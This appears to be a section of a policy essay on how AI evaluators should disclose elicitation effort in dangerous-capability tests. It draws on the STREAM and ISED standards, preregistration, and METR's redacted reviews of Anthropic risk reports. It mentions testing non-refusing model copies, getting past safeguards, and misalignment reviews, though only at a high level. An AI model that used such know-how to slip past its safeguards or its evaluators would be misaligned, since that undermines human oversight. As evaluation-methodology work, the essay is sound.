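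In the EU, officials supervise the test closely. They take part in every phase, check the choice of testers and can challenge the testers' plans. Firms that use their own staff must still bring in external testers for every third test. The flags also help, because a team can't reach one through paperwork alone. Common Criteria evaluators also work under an authority that monitors their experience and knowledge. The published guidance on elicitation creates no such authority, so a developer could give its own elicitation more points than it deserves.

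*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies and draws lessons from penetration testing, including PCI DSS, CBEST and TIBER-EU. Like Common Criteria, it uses a scale of assurance levels. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at level AAL-1. These levels apply to whole audits, which can cover a company's security and safety practices as well as its models, so they could not replace a separate rating of elicitation effort.

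*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is more useful for setting that effort. It proposes a systematic way to describe possible attackers before a developer releases an open-weight model. It notes that automated tests, expert red teams and uplift studies each make different assumptions about the attacker. A study of novices with chatbots, for instance, provides little evidence about a group that can fine-tune a model. If a profile gave such a group two experts, six months and $50,000, evaluators could enter those figures under expertise, time and compute, then compare them with what their own team had used.

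## What an evaluator must report about its elicitation

Readers can compare an evaluator's effort with an attacker's only if the evaluator describes it. Suppose a developer publishes this result:

> The model solved 21% of our hacking tasks, well below our danger threshold of 50%. It does not pose a serious cyber risk.

The model may be bad at hacking. It may also have refused many of the tasks, run out of tokens or lacked a tool it needed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that readers of developers' reports may be unable to tell whether a low score is due to the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody tried hard enough to get around. A more useful version of the statement takes about 200 words:

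> We tested the release version of the model and a copy that we had trained not to refuse. Both ran in a simple loop with a command line and Python, without internet access. Two engineers spent nine working days on elicitation. They tried 14 prompts and three scaffolds on 60 tuning tasks and kept the best. The appendix lists them all with their scores. They did no fine-tuning for hacking. Each version then made five attempts at each of 60 new tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt. The non-refusing copy succeeded in 21% of attempts (95% confidence interval 13–29%) and solved 38% of the tasks at least once. The release version succeeded in 9% of attempts. We read 50 of the copy's failed transcripts and found that the command-line tool had crashed in six of them. We have not corrected the score for this. Doubling the budget from 5 to 10 million tokens had raised the copy's success rate from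 16% to 21%, so a larger budget would probably raise it further, as would fine-tuning. We therefore treat 21% as a lower bound, which does not rule out a success rate above 50%.

The score is the same, but the developer can no longer present it as reassuring. Readers can also see what might still explain it. Refusals probably don't explain the 21%, and a simple change of wording is less likely to help after 14 prompts, but extra compute and fine-tuning might still make a large difference. If the tool crashed in 12% of all 237 failed attempts, and those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate would have been about 30%.

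Reporting results both with and without safeguards also guards against assuming that a model always scores higher without them. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher, which suggests that training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities.

### What the reporting standards cover

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for developers who publish the results of chemical and biological tests. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Three of its 28 criteria are about elicitation: which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, and which elicitation techniques they used. Other criteria cover the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty in the score, and results under alternative conditions. Developers who compare the model with human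 experts also have to explain how they got the experts to perform well, since tired or unmotivated experts would make the model look better.

Each criterion is worth half a point for meeting a minimum and one point for meeting the full standard. For the model version, the minimum is to state which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether the usual safeguards were in place. If they tested only an earlier version, full credit also requires the developer to estimate how much that version's capabilities differ from the released model's.

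Under STREAM, a developer gets credit only for information in the report itself, so readers don't have to piece the test together from several papers. The grade covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a terrible test. That account would still help readers see that the test was terrible, but a high grade is not evidence that the model is safe.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) has a shorter list for evaluators of all kinds. It asks them to state, at minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings (including version, temperature, and system and user prompts), the limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest. ISED's post doesn't mention token budgets, staff time or rejected prompts, so an evaluator could follow it closely without telling readers how much effort went into elicitation.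 Its main addition to STREAM is the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which matters when the developer is paying the evaluator or can withdraw access to the next model.

ISED describes its proposals as consistent with the reporting advice in NIST's AI 800-2. In its other draft, AI 800-1, NIST asks for enough detail to reproduce a test, but someone could reproduce a score without learning whether the evaluators had tried one prompt or fifty. The International Network asks for a record of rejected versions, which would show this.

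### Minimum and full disclosure

The standards together suggest a reasonable division between what every evaluator should report and what readers need for a high-stakes decision:

| Item | Minimum | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one | Estimated difference in capability from the released version |
| Scaffold | Name and general design | Code, or enough detail to rebuild it |
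| Tools | List of tools | Restrictions on each tool, such as blocked websites |
| Prompts | Final prompt and number tried | Every version, with its score and the reason for dropping it |
| Fine-tuning | Whether evaluators did any | Data, method, and scores before and after |
| Token budget | Cap per attempt, and whether the score was still rising | Full capability curve |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how the evaluator combined them | Results for each task |
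| Safeguards | Which were active | Scores with and without them |
| Staff time | Person-days spent on elicitation | Staff's skills and how they divided the time |
| Known shortfalls | Faults found and promising techniques not tried | Estimated effect of each on the score |

The minimum adds little work if the evaluator has kept ordinary records. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. ISED thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on the system's risks and potential impact. The minimum would be enough for a company choosing an email assistant, while a developer about to publish a model's weights should provide the full version.

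Neither STREAM nor ISED's post lists staff time as a separate item, although it is one of the easiest to report. Nine days' work by two engineers is 18 person-days, which readers can compare with the time a criminal group might spend. The figure is a poor guide to the engineers' skill, and a developer could inflate it by counting meetings, but it would still let readers see when an evaluation took only one afternoon.

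Known shortfalls in the elicitation are probably the most valuable thing to report, because outsiders are least likely to discover them. A reader can't tell from a score that the command-line tool kept crashing, or that the team ran out of time before it could try a promising scaffold.

### How rarely published studies give these details

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined what academic researchers report. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 met their criteria, which included testing a named model on a practical task and giving a numerical result. The audit's five main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and most of the papers were about medicine or fell outside all five.

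A DeepSeek language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers with a usable PDF. To check the extraction, Gringras and Salahshoor independently coded a sample of papers, and another model helped settle their disagreements.

Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the researchers ran the test. Of 524 papers whose main model had a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. After a correction for extraction errors, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, so a reader could easily mistake the failure of one badly configured model for a limit of all AI.

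Researchers often leave out details that matter for elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit in which Ko and colleagues checked 159 papers in leading medical journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% dealt with random variation in the answers, and 6.3% disclosed whether the model had web access.

The effects of small omissions can compound. In one of Gringras and Salahshoor's illustrations, nine aspects of a set-up each preserve 95% of a model's performance, which leaves 63% overall (0.95^9). At 90% each, 39% remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much a particular study has missed.

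The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available. On an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, the median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This result is less certain than the disclosure rates because few papers gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that researchers had run the test 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller there because researchers who report dates also choose newer models, or because the assumed dates for the other papers are too late, which would inflate the overall median.

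The search also probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two large subject areas, and papers with usable PDFs may not be typical. Academic studies differ from a government institute's tests for dangerous capabilities, so the rates can't be applied directly to UK AISI or METR. The rates are still good evidence that researchers won't reliably report their set-up unless someone requires it.

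Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers items including the model snapshot, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompting strategy. They want journals to enforce it, and funders to require it for grants and help researchers get access to models. Helping with access is sensible because a checklist won't help a team that can't afford a better test.

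### Registering the plan in advance

Even a detailed report can mislead if the evaluator decided what to include after seeing the results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that when developers report on new models, they say little about why they included particular benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. The paper proposes that evaluators settle the goals, design and project plan, and register these documents, before running the test. They may change the plan later, but they have to record and justify the changes.

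The idea of preregistration comes partly from medicine, where drug companies had an incentive to hide trials that showed a drug didn't work. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register their methods and analysis plans before a clinical trial. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score usually suits the developer, who may be tempted to stop elicitation early. A registered minimum for staff time and token budget would make stopping early harder to hide.

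Evaluators can register in advance how they will choose a prompt, as UK AISI has done, though not which prompt will win. They can also register the number of final tasks, the rules for excusing failures and what each result would mean. In one of STREAM's sample answers, an evaluator registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. The evaluator chose 60% because science undergraduates scored that on the same multiple-choice questions. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model had the skills.

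If the developer in the hacking example had registered that a score would count as reassuring only once it had levelled off, it could not have published the first version of its statement without admitting that it had changed its plan. Evaluators should still be able to improve a test after registering it. If they planned to use 5 million tokens but continued to 10 million because the score was rising, they should report both the planned result of 16% and the later result of 21%, and explain the change.

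The protocol is most useful for small and medium-sized teams that have no established procedure. A team with only a week of access to a model would need to write most of the plan before access begins. Registration can't make a poor plan good. A developer could register two days of prompting and carry it out faithfully, but readers would at least know that this was the plan from the start.

### What evaluators have reason to withhold

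The prompt that works best for making a model break into computers is also useful to criminals. ISED warns that publishing every detail of a test that tries to bypass a model's safeguards would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers who need to fix the weaknesses.

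McCaslin and colleagues similarly let developers omit sensitive information without losing credit if they confirm in the report that they gave it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about it. For example, a developer could disclose that two unnamed techniques raised the score from 21% to 34%, and the institute could confirm that it had read the transcripts and reproduced the gain. A statement that the institute had only received the information would be much less useful.

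Most of the minimum items don't need to go into the annex. An attacker gains very little from learning that two engineers worked on a test for nine days and allowed five attempts per task, so the risk of misuse is a weak reason to omit those figures.

Commercial secrets are a second reason for withholding details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the details the company considers commercially sensitive. Its alternative to publishing them is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and conclusions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company also thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which addresses part of ISED's concern about conflicts of interest.

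Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the evaluators' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is still too immature for clean verification. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument applies well to elicitation because outsiders can point out a missed technique only if they know which ones the evaluators tried.

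A third problem is that published test items may end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends keeping a large share of the items private and comparing scores on the private and published items. If a model scored 80% on the published items and 55% on private items of similar difficulty, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect a leak. STREAM requires one sample item, with dangerous details removed if necessary, to give readers some idea of a private test. For full credit, developers must also state whether the sample is typical.

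In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme that gives developers no access to its data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with models that handle images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Outsiders can't check private data for faulty tasks, so faults like those in the airline customer-service benchmark could go unnoticed for years.

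### Declaring what a company has redacted

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is an example of how to report missing evidence. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a much broader subject than an elicitation test covers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

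METR used that right. It also published Anthropic's reason for removing most of the key evidence, which was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

These terms allowed public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction terms, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

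Readers can't check evidence left out of a report, even if they know it is missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow AI research down, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full report. The loss is greater because much of the redacted evidence, as METR acknowledges, had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

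Even so, the declaration improves on some earlier terms. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same document for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, as they reported. But when a company can veto publication, readers can't know whether it has vetoed other reviews, because those would never appear.

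A report can leave out evidence even if nothing is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

After METR tested GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of it had affected the conclusions. Evaluators could make the same kind of declaration about elicitation. If a company removed the description of a fine-tuning method from the report, the evaluator could disclose that a method was missing, how much it had raised the score and whether the conclusion depended on it.
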